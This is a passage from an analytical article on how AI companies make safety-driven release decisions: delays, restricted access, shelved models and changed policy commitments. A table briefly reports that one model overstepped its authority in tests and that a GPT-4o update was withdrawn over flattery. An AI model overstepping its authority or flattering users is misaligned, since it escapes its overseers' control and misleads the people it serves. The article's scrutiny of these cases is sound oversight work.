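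The effect of the six-week delay also depends on how fast Anthropic is moving. METR, which had access to internal data and interviewed staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI quotes Amodei calling the delay "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could be substantial in that sense without cancelling out the faster pace. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company working at double speed would still make about 1.8 times as much progress over the year as it did before.

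### How far written rules explain the decisions

| Decision | Main evidence beforehand | Rule stated beforehand | What the developer did | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users liked it; some expert testers had doubts | None for flattery | Released it, then withdrew it within days | Tests for flattery, and behaviour problems can block a launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview | It could find and exploit unknown software flaws | None that required the restriction | Gave access only to selected partners | Clearer wording of a weapons threshold |
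| GPT-6 Astra | Possible, then confirmed, Critical hacking ability | A Critical threshold with required safeguards | Released it with advanced hacking blocked for most users | Plans to widen access to the blocked abilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | It overstepped its authority in tests | A general promise to block launches over behaviour | Shelved the planned release | No new release plan announced with the decision |
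| Model 2 | It was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 | None needed, as no release was planned | Kept it for internal use | Nothing that Anthropic linked to this decision |
| Anthropic's November delay | Filters below standard; no incident behind the training delay | No published level | Held back releases, pretraining and some uses | Review due in January |

GPT-6 Astra was the only case in which a company applied a published capability threshold that named the risk in question. Even then, someone had to judge whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient. The other decisions depended mainly on judgement, which led Anthropic to restrict a model when its thresholds did not require it to, and led OpenAI to release one that some of its own testers had doubts about. Six cases cannot show which approach works better, particularly as both companies chose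 what to disclose about them.

### Who supplies the evidence

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. In a September essay, Amodei conceded that Anthropic chooses what its long reports include and omit (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A company can report every test accurately and still omit, for example, that sales staff argued for an earlier release date.

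Outside evaluators offer a partial remedy. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have people inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that tests and audits will have much effect unless someone can act on a bad result. In his view, a company could easily write a risk report that met a legal requirement but told readers little.

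Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a Californian law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. The system card for Mythos Preview shows that the two define catastrophic risk differently. The legal definition includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. Under the company's own policy, the term refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. The same model could pose a low risk under one definition and a higher risk under the other, so a reader has to know which definition a claim of low risk uses.

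### Safety, competition and publicity

Developers may also have had reasons largely unrelated to safety for each decision to hold something back. Limiting access to a model famous for hacking attracts attention, and keeping a model internal may give its owner an advantage over competitors.

Anthropic announced the November delay to pretraining 11 days after its shares began trading. A critic at Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also continued to release products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before the listing.

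The same post contains evidence that the delay was real. According to the post, Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month, listing this among the business risks in its share sale documents. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in such documents. If the post is correct, Anthropic did not invent the delay for the essay, though it may still have announced the delay so prominently a month later for publicity.

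The share price is inconclusive evidence on this question. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but Tech Trenches notes that a widely followed stock index was adding the company at the close of trading that day, which forced many funds to buy.

Better evidence would have to be recorded before the decision. Anthropic could give its embedded evaluators a dated plan stating when pretraining was due to begin and which conditions had to be met first, much as researchers preregister a study. The evaluators could later confirm whether the company had followed the plan, without publishing any trade secrets. This would show whether the conditions had any influence on the date, though it would not reveal anyone's motives.

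### Releases that went ahead despite a warning

Companies have more reason to announce that they held back a model for safety than that they released one despite a warning. The public learnt that OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update only because the update failed so visibly that the company had to explain it.

Journalists sometimes find other cases by comparing documents. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* examines the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards after evaluators found that it might help novices make biological weapons. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define the next level of risk, and tests that would warn of it, before reaching this one. Its policy at the time of the release included thresholds for the next level but not the detailed warning tests.

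Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that it had changed the system in October 2024. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, but the main list of revisions did not mention it. Few people would have found the change without already knowing about the original promise. Anthropic did apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4, but it had already rewritten the rule that could have delayed the release.

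These missing cases make it hard to judge how seriously a developer should take an early warning. Suppose OpenAI's testers had expressed similar doubts about 20 updates, and only the GPT-4o update went wrong. Their doubts would have been justified 5% of the time, and blocking every launch they doubted would have held back 19 updates that turned out fine. If they had expressed doubts only twice, the figure would be 50%. OpenAI could work out the actual figure if it recorded what its testers said before each launch, including the launches that went well.
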